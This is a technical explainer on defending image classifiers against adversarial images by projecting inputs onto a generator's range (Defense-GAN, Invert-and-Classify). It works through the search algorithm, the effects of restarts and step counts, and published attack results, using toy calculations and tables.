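# Searching a generator's latent space to defend image classifiers: cost, reliability and attacks

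## Adversarial images, generators and the idea of projection

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a label. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks whose last layer gives a probability for each possible label, and they return the most probable one. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that one can take an image that such a network labels correctly, change it by an amount too small for a person to notice, and get a wrong label. An image deliberately changed in this way is called an adversarial image. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a standard network for photographs, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

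The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial images to the training set to make the classifier harder to fool. A projection defence leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses a second network, a generator, that produces images of the kind being classified, such as digits or faces. The defence finds the generator output closest to the incoming image and gives that output to the classifier instead.

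### Measuring a small change

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The original image is $x$ and the change to it is $\delta$, so the adversarial image is $x+\delta$. The size of $\delta$ is usually measured in one of two norms. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in one of these norms.

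A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. If every one of them changes by 0.3, the Euclidean length is

$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.3^2} = 28 \times 0.3 = 8.4.$$

The two budgets still allow different changes. Under a max-norm budget of 0.3, no pixel can move by more than 0.3, whereas a Euclidean budget of 8.4 would let the attacker flip about 70 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke on a digit. Euclidean lengths also grow with the size of the image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so changing each by 0.3 gives a length of about 33. Some papers also divide the length by the number of pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) does this, so its budget of 0.005 for 28 by 28 images is a length of about 3.9, less than half of 8.4.

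A budget only makes sense if changes within it leave an image's true label the same. A change of 0.3 leaves most handwritten digits readable, because their pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. But Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) remark in *Defense-GAN* that the same change makes some pictures of clothing hard to classify even for a person.

### How attackers find the change

Most attacks reuse the gradient calculation that trains the classifier. Training uses a loss $J(x,y)$, which is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

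The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that gradient once. It moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right).$$

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small changes to each pixel can fool a classifier. The model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the max norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Neural networks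 are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the explanation to apply. A single FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave one of their digit classifiers an error rate of 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. "Projected" refers to this correction, not to generators. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

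The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $p$ picks the norm, $f$ is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and a search over the constant $c$ balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. Many defences in this field have a similar history, so a figure for robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly) means little without the attack and the budget behind it.

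What the attacker knows also matters. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the classifier. In the version that Samangouei and colleagues tested, the attacker sends images to the classifier, collects the labels, trains a substitute network on them, and runs FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images often fool the original classifier too. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the generator and the search procedure. Projection defences usually begin their search at random points. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know only the distribution of the random numbers, while Samangouei and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the starting points themselves. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a defence appears weaker against black-box attacks than white-box ones, its white-box test was probably faulty.

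Nearly all the experiments use one of five image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.
- Fashion-MNIST: articles of clothing, in the same format and numbers.
- CelebA: more than 200,000 colour photographs of faces, which the Defense-GAN experiments cropped, shrank to 64 by 64 pixels and classified by gender.
- CIFAR-10: small colour images in ten classes.
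- ImageNet: large photographs in 1,000 classes.

MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 is much easier than ImageNet. Success on digits is weak evidence about photographs.

### From a latent code to an image

A generator $G$ takes a short vector $z$, the latent code, and returns an image $G(z)$. To generate a new image, one draws the numbers in $z$ at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution, and runs the network once. In Defense-GAN's MNIST generator, a typical small one, the first layer expands the code into 4,096 numbers, three more layers turn these into a grid of pixels, and a final function maps each pixel to a value between 0 and 1. All of these operations are differentiable, so a program can compute how the image would change with each number in the code, as a search by gradient descent requires.

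The two common kinds of generator differ mainly in their training. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between updates that make the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones and updates that make the generator better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real. In the ideal limit, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half. After training, a projection defence needs only the generator.

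A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they are trained toward the same objective. An encoder compresses each training image into a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt image while keeping the codes close to a simple distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution also decodes into a plausible image. The decoder then serves as $G$. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) point out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a GAN's generator and a VAE's decoder have similar architectures.

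The range of the generator is the set of all images that it can produce, over all possible codes. If an image had only three pixels, every possible image would be a point in three-dimensional space. If the latent code were a single number, $G(z)$ would trace a curve through that space as the number varied, and a point chosen at random would have no chance of lying exactly on the curve. Arjovsky and Bottou proved more generally that, for networks built from the usual layers, the range has measure zero if the code has fewer numbers than the image. This means that the range takes up no volume among all possible images. The proof depends on the usual layers because a short code alone does not guarantee measure zero, as some continuous curves fill a whole square.

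A thin range can still pass close to every image, just as a wire can wind through a room so densely that every point is near some piece of it. The distance from adversarial images to the range therefore has to be measured, because the lemma does not determine it.

### The data manifold is not the range

Projection defences assume that legitimate images occupy a thin, smooth subset of all possible images, called the data manifold. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, model it as separate pieces that do not touch, one for each class. *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) treats data with several classes in the same way. Nobody has a formula for this manifold, only a sample of images from it.

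The generator's range serves as a substitute for the data manifold because one can compute with it. The two are different sets, although some papers treat them as the same. Arjovsky and Bottou show that two thin surfaces in a high-dimensional space will almost never coincide over any sizeable region, since the slightest random shift of either one breaks the match. Their experiment also suggests that the sets differ. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator quickly reached perfect accuracy, sometimes within 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were remarkably good.

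A defence that looks for the nearest generated image only needs the surfaces of real and generated images to be close, and two surfaces can lie very close together while hardly sharing a point. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the expected distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero, given enough capacity and training that converges to the true distribution. Real training runs satisfy those conditions only roughly, so some distance remains, and it has to be measured for each generator and dataset.

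### The projection hypothesis

The exact projection of an image $x$ is the image in the range that is closest to it:

$$G(z^*), \quad \text{where } z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2.$$

The hypothesis is that legitimate images lie near the generator's range and that adversarial changes move them away from it. If so, moving to the nearest image in the range undoes most of the change, and the classifier receives something close to the original. Jang and colleagues reason from an ideal case in which the classifier labels every point of the data manifold correctly. Any image it mislabels must lie off the manifold, so an attacker has to leave the manifold to succeed, and returning to the nearest point on it may be expected to restore the correct label.

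A simplified calculation shows roughly how much projection could remove. Suppose the generator's range contained the original image and were flat near it, with 100 dimensions out of 784. Projection would then remove the part of any change to the image that is perpendicular to the range and keep the part that runs along it. On average, a change in a random direction has 100/784 of its squared length along the range, so a change of length 8.4 would typically shrink to about 3. But attackers do not choose directions at random, and one who knows the generator can look for a change that runs entirely along the range, which projection would not reduce at all.

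Some direct evidence supports the hypothesis for simple attacks. Samangouei and colleagues measured the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the image that the search returns, for clean test images and for FGSM versions of them. The errors differed enough to detect attacks when the search was thorough. With a very small search budget, the detector could not catch attacks without also raising many false alarms. FGSM is not designed to keep images near the range, so the test does not show what happens with attacks that are.

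For a projection defence to return the right label, three things must hold:

1. The range must cover real images, with a close match for every legitimate input.
2. The search must find the nearest image in the range, or one about as good.
3. The nearest image must have the right label.

The first can fail if the generator is poorly trained. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator may collapse many different codes onto the same image, and a generator that has lost a style of handwriting will replace a digit in that style with some other digit. The second is doubtful because the distance is a highly non-convex function of the code, with many local minima where gradient descent can stop. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, concede that in practice they use whatever gradient descent returns. It is therefore useful to distinguish the exact projection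 from the approximate one that a search returns. The third can fail even with a perfect search, because the generator's range may itself contain adversarial images.

The first and third conditions also conflict. A generator that could produce every possible image would cover all real images perfectly, but projection onto its range would change nothing, leaving every attack intact. A generator that could produce only one clean digit per class would remove almost any perturbation but get unusual handwriting wrong. The defence needs a generator with a range just rich enough for the legitimate images, and GANs and VAEs are not trained directly for that.

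Other defences of the same years moved images towards the data without searching a latent space. MagNet, by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen (2017), passes the input through an autoencoder that reconstructs it to look more like a normal image. This takes a single forward pass, and Carlini and Wagner soon broke the defence by differentiating through it. PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues (2018), uses a model of pixel probabilities to adjust the input, pixel by pixel, towards a more probable image within a fixed distance. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a max-norm budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. Defense-GAN and the closely related Invert-and-Classify instead run a new gradient descent on the latent code for each image. Samangouei and colleagues considered this the most important difference from MagNet, because a white-box attacker would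 have to differentiate through the whole descent.

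## The search, step by step

Defense-GAN and Invert-and-Classify run essentially the same search. Both minimise the squared distance $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$ over the code $z$ and classify the best image they find. Squaring the distance simplifies the gradient without changing which image is nearest. Two groups arrived at this search independently in 2017, and Jalal and colleagues report that they found the Defense-GAN manuscript online while writing their own.

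### One descent, then several

A descent begins with a random latent code $z_0$. The program generates the image $G(z_0)$, which at first has nothing to do with the input, and subtracts $x$ from it pixel by pixel. It then computes the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the code:

$$\nabla_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 = 2\,J(z)^\top\,(G(z)-x).$$

Here $J(z)$ is the table of how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. If raising one number would mostly darken pixels that are currently too bright, the gradient for that number is negative, and the program raises it. In practice the program never writes out $J(z)$. It runs the generator forwards once and propagates the difference image backwards once, as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and only the code changes:

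$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_z \|G(z_t)-x\|_2^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. (The appendix of *Defense-GAN* prints this update with a plus sign, which would climb instead of descend. The Invert-and-Classify pseudocode has the minus.)

After $L$ steps the program records the code and its error, draws a fresh random code and starts again. It does this $R$ times and keeps the best result:

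```
input: image x, generator G, classifier C,
       steps L, restarts R, step size α

best_error ← infinity
for r = 1 to R:
    z ← random code from a Gaussian
    for t = 1 to L:
        z ← z − α · gradient of ‖G(z) − x‖² at z
    error ← ‖G(z) − x‖²
    if error < best_error:
        best_error ← error
        best_z ← z
return C(G(best_z))
```

The program doesn't call the classifier until the last line. This is why Samangouei and colleagues could present Defense-GAN as an add-on for any classifier, with no assumption about the attack. But the program also chooses among images by pixel distance alone, so if a wrong digit is slightly nearer to the input than the right one, it returns the wrong digit.

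The two methods used this loop with rather different settings:

| | Defense-GAN | Invert-and-Classify |
|---|---|---|
| Generator for digits | Wasserstein GAN | VAE decoder, code of 20 numbers |
| Generator for faces | Wasserstein GAN with one more layer | BEGAN, code of 128 numbers |
| Starting points, $R$ | 10 (2 for faces) | 1 |
| Steps from each, $L$ | 200 | typically more than 2,000 |
| If the final error is large | optional alarm | input rejected |

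The Wasserstein GAN and BEGAN are variants of the GAN with different training losses. Samangouei and colleagues chose the Wasserstein GAN because it trains more stably. For the descent, Jalal and colleagues used Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent that uses recent gradients to adapt the step size for each number in the code. Their initial learning rate was 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for faces.

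Defense-GAN runs ten descents of 200 steps each, which makes 2,000 gradient computations per digit. Invert-and-Classify does a broadly similar amount of computation per digit in one long descent. Whether this difference matters depends on the shape of the function they are descending.

### Why the starting point matters

For a fixed input, the squared distance is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the generated image's pixels, but it need not be convex as a function of the code, because the generator is a nonlinear neural network. Two quite different codes can both produce images that resemble the input, while the codes between them produce images that resemble it much less. The error then has two valleys with a ridge between them. If the generator were linear, the error would also be bowl-shaped as a function of the code. The search would then be an ordinary least-squares problem, and every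 descent with a suitable step size would reach the same lowest error.

A generator with a single latent number and two "pixels" is enough to show this, if one ignores the usual limits on pixel values. Let

$$G(z) = (z, z^2).$$

Its range is a parabola. Take the input $x=(0.2,\,2)$, which lies inside the parabola, a little to the right of its axis. The squared distance and its slope are

$$D(z) = (z-0.2)^2 + (z^2-2)^2, \qquad D'(z) = 4z^3 - 6z - 0.4.$$

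The slope is zero at three codes:

| Code $z$ | Image $G(z)$ | Squared distance | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.257 | (1.257, 1.580) | 1.29 | nearest image |
| −0.067 | (−0.067, 0.004) | 4.05 | top of the ridge |
| −1.190 | (−1.190, 1.416) | 2.27 | second, worse valley |

Suppose the step size is 0.05 and the descent starts at $z=0.5$. The slope there is −2.9, so the first step moves the code to 0.645. The next two steps take it to 0.805 and 0.962, and after ten steps it is at 1.256, which is the right answer for practical purposes. A descent from −0.5 goes the other way, through −0.605 and −0.722, and settles near −1.190. Another 2,000 steps would not help, because the slope there is zero and the code stops moving.

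A start drawn from a standard normal distribution falls to the left of the ridge about 47% of the time. Provided that the steps are small enough not to jump over the ridge, a single descent therefore returns the wrong point almost half the time. (The proviso is a real one. At a step size of 0.05, a start at $z=3$ has a slope of 89.6 and leaps straight to −1.48, on the wrong side.) Ten independent starts all fall on the wrong side with probability

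$$0.473^{10} \approx 0.0006,$$

or about 0.06%. Since the program keeps the result with the smallest error, one good start among the ten is enough.

Suppose the right arm of the parabola is one class and the left arm another. The nearest image belongs to the right-hand class, but a single descent ends in the left-hand class 47% of the time, even with no attacker. The random starting point determines which arm the search ends on, so the same image submitted twice could get two different labels.

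Only experiments can show how far this carries over to real generators. A generator of digits has many latent numbers, and there is no reason to expect just two valleys of similar width. If only 1% of random starts led to the best valley, ten restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Samangouei and colleagues found that restarts had an extremely pronounced effect, which they too attributed to the many local minima.

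### What the classifier should learn from

The reconstruction given to the classifier may have lost a thin stroke or the texture of a fabric. The designer can therefore train the classifier on the original training images, their reconstructions, or a mixture of both.

Samangouei and colleagues argue that the choice between originals and reconstructions should not matter in theory, because an ideal generator reproduces clean images almost exactly. The choice made little difference on digits, where the two versions' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other for all eight pairings of classifier and substitute network under black-box FGSM attacks with a max-norm budget of 0.3.

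Results were less consistent on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, where the gap under the same attacks reached 8 points and the classifier trained on originals was ahead in five of the eight pairings. A different classifier in the same paper did better when trained on reconstructions, both on clean images (91% against 84%) and under attack (51% against 46%). The accuracies under attack apply only to the attacks of the time, and attackers later defeated both defences. The clean accuracies still hold, and the 7-point difference suggests that this generator's pictures of clothing differed enough from real ones for the classifier to benefit from training on them.

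So there is a case for reconstructions when the generator is imperfect, which it always is to some degree, but they require extra computation. The Defense-GAN experiments trained on 50,000 images. At 2,000 gradient computations per image, reconstructing them all once takes 100 million, and reconstructing them again for each of ten passes through the data would take a billion. In the instructions for their code, Samangouei and colleagues warn that repeating the reconstructions, which they call "online training", will take a while if $L$ is large. A comment in Inv-GAN's *whitebox.py* (2019), a test script for a follow-up to Defense-GAN, describes reconstructing the images once and reusing them as faster but less accurate.

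Training on reconstructions also makes the search somewhat less convenient as an add-on, because the classifier becomes fitted to one generator and one set of search settings, and changing either may mean training it again. Failed searches also add mislabeled images to the training set. If the search turns a 4 into a 9, for example, the new 9 keeps the label 4. The main white-box results for Defense-GAN come from classifiers trained on reconstructions, so an owner can't use them to predict how well an existing classifier would work with the search placed in front of it. The Invert-and-Classify results are a better guide. When Jalal and colleagues put their search in front of a gender classifier for CelebA faces, accuracy on clean images fell from 97% to 84%.

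### Other uses of the same search

Some later defences keep the search and drop the separate classifier. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, write the whole family as

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\, \ell_G(z;x), \qquad y^* = h(z^*;x),$$

where $\ell_G$ measures how badly a code fits the input and $h$ turns the best code into a label. In Defense-GAN, $\ell_G$ is the squared distance and $h$ runs an ordinary classifier on $G(z^*)$.

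Analysis by Synthesis, a defence from 2019, trains a separate VAE for each class. It searches all of them and returns the class whose VAE fits the input best, so classifying a digit takes ten searches. MoG-VAE, also from 2019, uses a single VAE whose latent codes form one cluster per class. It takes the label from the cluster that $z^*$ most probably belongs to and uses the generated image only to guide the search.

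Analysis by Synthesis also adds a term to the objective. Chen and colleagues write it as a divergence between two Gaussians, which works out as half the squared length of the code. A generator learns to produce good images only from the kind of codes used in training, and codes drawn from a Gaussian have a typical length. The penalty discourages the search from moving to much longer codes. Defense-GAN's objective has no such term, so any code, however unusual, counts as an improvement if it brings the generated image closer to the input.

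For ImageNet, where a good generator was hard to train, Jalal and colleagues searched over a network's weights instead of its input code. They gave an untrained convolutional network a fixed, random input code and ran gradient descent on its weights until its output resembled the image. This method relies on the deep image prior, a finding by Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues that such a network tends to reproduce the natural-looking parts of an image before the noise. The program has to stop early because the network will eventually reproduce the adversarial change as well. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with small adversarial changes, the method raised accuracy from 5% to 49%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 71% to 52%. This was a weak test of the defence because the attack targeted the unprotected classifier.

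### Rejecting inputs that do not fit

The search produces an image and a reconstruction error, and a large error can be a sign of an attack.

Invert-and-Classify first runs the descent to get $z^*$. If $\|G(z^*)-x\|_2 \ge \eta$, it rejects the input as unnatural; otherwise, it classifies $G(z^*)$. The designer chooses the threshold $\eta$.

The rule limits what an attacker can do. Suppose that a clean image and its adversarial version are a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ apart and that the defence accepts both. Each reconstruction is then less than $\eta$ from its own input, so by the triangle inequality the two reconstructions are less than

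$$2\eta + \varepsilon$$

apart. To change the label, the attacker needs two generated images within that distance of each other that the classifier labels differently. A low threshold makes such pairs harder to find, but it also rejects more legitimate images that the generator happens to reproduce badly.

The defence can also reject an input because the search failed. In the parabola example, the right-hand valley is at a distance of 1.14 from the input and the left-hand one at 1.51. With a threshold of 1.3, the defence would accept the input if the search ended in the right-hand valley and reject it if the search ended in the left-hand one. A large error can therefore mean either that the image is far from the range or that the search got stuck. The pseudocode for Invert-and-Classify runs the search from only one start, so there is no second result to compare with the first.

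Samangouei and colleagues treat detection as a separate use of Defense-GAN. They flag an attack when the squared error exceeds a threshold $\theta$, which is the same test with $\theta=\eta^2$. To evaluate it without choosing one threshold, they drew ROC curves from the errors of clean and FGSM images. These plot the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The number of restarts had a large effect on the curves. This fits the parabola example, since a search that gets stuck on a clean image produces a false alarm.

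Detection got worse as the perturbation shrank, and with very small perturbations the detector could not catch attacks while keeping false alarms low. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a clean digit lies at a distance of 4 from the generator's range and the attack moves it at right angles to the range. An FGSM change of 0.3 per pixel has a length of up to 8.4, so the distance can grow to about $\sqrt{4^2+8.4^2}=9.3$. A change of 0.1 has a length of up to 2.8, so the distance can grow only to about 4.9. If the distance for clean digits varies between, say, 3 and 6, only the larger attack stands out.

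Jalal and colleagues also found larger errors for adversarial digits than for natural ones. They made the adversarial digits by attacking a VAE that reconstructs the image in one pass, using an encoder instead of the search. In the examples they show, the encoder produced a code for the wrong digit, but gradient descent found codes whose images were closer to the input and had the right label.

A detector can miss a small perturbation without harm if projection removes it. This was largely true of black-box FGSM on MNIST. With 400 steps and ten starts, Samangouei and colleagues measured 98.7% accuracy on clean digits and 98.6% at a budget of 0.1, so there were almost no added errors for a detector to catch. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.4% at the same budget, so the attack was changing predicted labels even at a size where detection is hardest.

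## How many steps and starting points are needed

The most detailed measurements of the search come from an appendix to *Defense-GAN*, in which Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of steps, $L$, and the number of starting points, $R$, separately. They used one classifier, a small convolutional network called model F, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They raised $L$ from 25 to 1,600 with $R$ held at 10, and raised $R$ from 1 to 20 (10 on Fashion-MNIST) with $L$ held at 100. At each setting they measured accuracy on clean images and on images from a black-box FGSM attack with a max-norm budget of 0.3.

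This attack is weak. The attacker trains a substitute network, starting from only 150 real images, and takes a single gradient step on it, without using the generator or the search. The accuracies under attack therefore measure how well the search handles one fixed kind of noise, not how secure the defense is. Jalal and colleagues later used an attack aimed at the generator to cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 5% at its recommended settings.

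### More steps

These are the results for the classifier trained on reconstructions, with ten starting points:

| Steps, $L$ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
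| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

On clean digits, accuracy rises with every increase in $L$. On attacked digits, it rises until 400 steps, stays level to 800 and then drops by more than two points. The drop is larger than the reported spreads, which are 0.3 points at 400 steps and 0.6 at 1,600. The classifier trained on original images shows the same pattern, peaking at 93.1% at 400 steps and falling to 90.1% at 1,600.

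Fashion-MNIST gives much weaker evidence of a decline. The fall from 55.2% to 53.4% is smaller than the spread of the second figure, and the classifier trained on originals did best under attack at 1,600 steps. The clean figures are also odd. Model F reaches 96.4% on reconstructions, which can hardly contain more information than the originals, yet none of the undefended classifiers in the paper's main comparison exceeds 93.5% on clean Fashion-MNIST. Model F is not in that comparison, which may explain the difference, but the trend in that column is safer to use than the absolute figures.

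Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop on MNIST to the descent fitting the generated image to the attacked image $x+\delta$. With too many steps, the generated image starts to reproduce part of the perturbation $\delta$ as well.

A simplified calculation shows why the perturbation might come back late. Suppose the generator is linear near a good code. Some changes to the code alter the image strongly and others only faintly. If moving the code by one unit in some direction changes the image by a length $s$, and these directions do not interfere with each other, each step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by

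$$1 - 2\alpha s^2.$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.05, the factor is 0.9 for a strong direction with $s=1$ and 0.999 for a weak one with $s=0.1$. After 100 steps, the descent has matched nearly all of what it can in the strong direction but only about 10% in the weak one. The weak direction reaches 33% after 400 steps and 80% after 1,600.

The strong directions might control the slant or thickness of a digit. The weak ones would add fine detail, some from the real handwriting and some from the part of the perturbation that the generator can reproduce. A longer descent recovers both kinds of detail, so extra steps only help on clean images but eventually do harm on attacked ones.

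If this is right, stopping early is part of the defence. The program does better on attacked digits when the search stops somewhat short of the nearest image, and a perfect search would probably score below the 93.3% peak. The generator's range would also explain less of how the defence works, because in practice a descent of 400 steps reaches only some of the images in that range.

### More starting points

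Restarts had a larger effect. With 100 steps from each start, the results on MNIST were:

| Starts, $R$ | Trained on reconstructions, clean | Trained on reconstructions, attacked | Trained on originals, clean | Trained on originals, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% | 64.4% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% | 80.8% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% | 92.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 95.6% | 89.1% |
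| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

With a single short descent, the defense misclassifies about a third of clean digits. Accuracy was still rising at 20 starts in all four columns, so the sweep does not show where it levels off.

The computation needed for the search grows roughly with $L \times R$, so settings should be compared at the same total number of steps. For the classifier trained on reconstructions, with 2,000 steps in total, 20 starts of 100 steps gave 94.6% accuracy under attack and 10 starts of 200 gave 92.1%. With 500 steps in total, 10 starts of 50 gave 85.2% and 5 starts of 100 gave 82.0%. At both totals, spreading the steps over more starts worked better. Under attack, 20 starts of 100 steps also beat 10 starts of any length, including those with eight times as many steps in total. Restarts can also run in parallel, whereas the steps of one descent have to run one after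 another.

This must have a limit, because a descent of two or three steps would hardly leave its random starting point. The sweeps did not combine very short descents with very many starts, so they do not show where the limit is. Shorter descents also seem to make a classifier trained on originals less accurate. On clean digits, it scored 97.5% with 20 starts of 100 steps and 99.7% with 10 starts of 1,600 steps. The classifier trained on reconstructions scored about 99.7% in both cases. A plausible reason is that after 100 steps the image often shows the right digit without its finer detail, and only the second classifier was trained on such images.

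On Fashion-MNIST, going from 1 start to 10 raised accuracy under attack from 35.0% to 48.1%. Accuracy on clean images was erratic for the classifier trained on originals: 56.0% with 1 start, 77.9% with 2, 67.3% with 5 and 81.9% with 10. If the earlier starts stay the same, adding more can't increase the reconstruction error, so the drop of almost 11 points is hard to attribute to the search. The reported spreads for these figures are all below half a point, so either they leave out a larger source of variation or the paper has a misprint. Even on MNIST, two results at $L=100$ and $R=10$ differ by 0.8 points on clean digits, so differences of about a point in these tables are weak evidence.

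### Do restarts fail independently?

The parabola example in the previous section treated each restart as a fresh draw with the same chance of success. If that held for real images, a share $q$ of wrong labels with one start would become $q^R$ with $R$ starts. The classifier trained on originals is the better one for testing this, because its training does not depend on the search settings. It got 35.6% of clean digits wrong with a single start, which gives the following predictions:

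| Starts, $R$ | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.3% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 92.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95.6% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 97.5% |

The measured accuracies are well below what independent starts would give. If a second start never makes a correct result wrong, the figures imply that 54% of the digits that failed from the first start also failed from the second, compared with 36% of digits in general. Later starts helped even less. Going from 5 starts to 10 removed only 44% of the remaining errors, as did going from 10 to 20, whereas five more independent starts would have removed over 99%.

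The obvious explanation is that some images are harder to search for than others. Suppose the search fails from 85% of starting points for one digit in five, and from 23% for the rest. Accuracy would then be 64.6% with one start, 81.3% with two, 91.1% with five and 96.1% with ten, which is close to the measurements. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so these rates are only an example. But it seems hard to explain the table unless failures are concentrated to some degree in hard images.

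An image may be hard because random starts seldom lead to a good minimum, or because the descent is approaching one but needs more than 100 steps. The step sweep mostly supports the second explanation. With ten starts, raising $L$ from 100 to 1,600 cut the same classifier's clean errors from 4.4% to 0.3%. A small-step descent that has settled in a poor local minimum does not escape by continuing, so most of the digits misclassified at 100 steps must already have had at least one useful start among the ten. This somewhat weakens Samangouei and colleagues' explanation of the restart effect, which rests on local minima alone. Some restarts may help because they begin closer to a good minimum and reach it within the step limit.

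All of this uses accuracy as a proxy for whether the search succeeded. But the classifier can give the right label when the search gets stuck on a different 7, or the wrong label when the search finds the nearest image. Reconstruction errors for individual images would show how well each search did, but the tables do not include them.

On harder data, reconstruction error can be a poor guide to classifier accuracy. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of reconstructing clean CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary gradient descent for 200 steps gave the smallest mean squared error, 0.03, but a classifier labeled only 44% of the results correctly. Images from a trained encoder had an error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 59%. Running 200 steps of descent from the encoder's code lowered the error to 0.08 and left accuracy at 59%. Ordinary descent matched the pixels better but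 lost more of what identified the object. A defender who tuned $L$ and $R$ by reconstruction error alone would have chosen the method with the lowest classifier accuracy of the three.

### Very long descents and stochastic clipping

Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested how well a search from a single starting point works when it runs far longer. They generated an image from a random code, then ran gradient descent from another random code to recover the first one. Since the target image came from the generator, they knew a perfect match existed. Their generator was a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, with codes of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

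After 100,000 updates, plain descent had recovered 98% of 1,000 codes under the strictest of four criteria, an average squared difference per number below 0.0001. Ordinary clipping, the usual remedy when a code leaves the permitted range, moves each out-of-range number back to the nearest boundary, −1 or 1. It raised the success rate only to 98.4%, and in the failed runs some numbers were stuck at a boundary.

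Lipton and Tripathi's alternative, stochastic clipping, replaces each number that leaves the allowed range with a random value from the whole range. A number drawn uniformly has almost no chance of lying exactly on the boundary, so a code stuck there is probably wrong. Replacing only the out-of-range numbers restarts the search in those coordinates and keeps the others, which takes much less computation than a full restart if the others are already right. With this change, all 1,000 runs succeeded.

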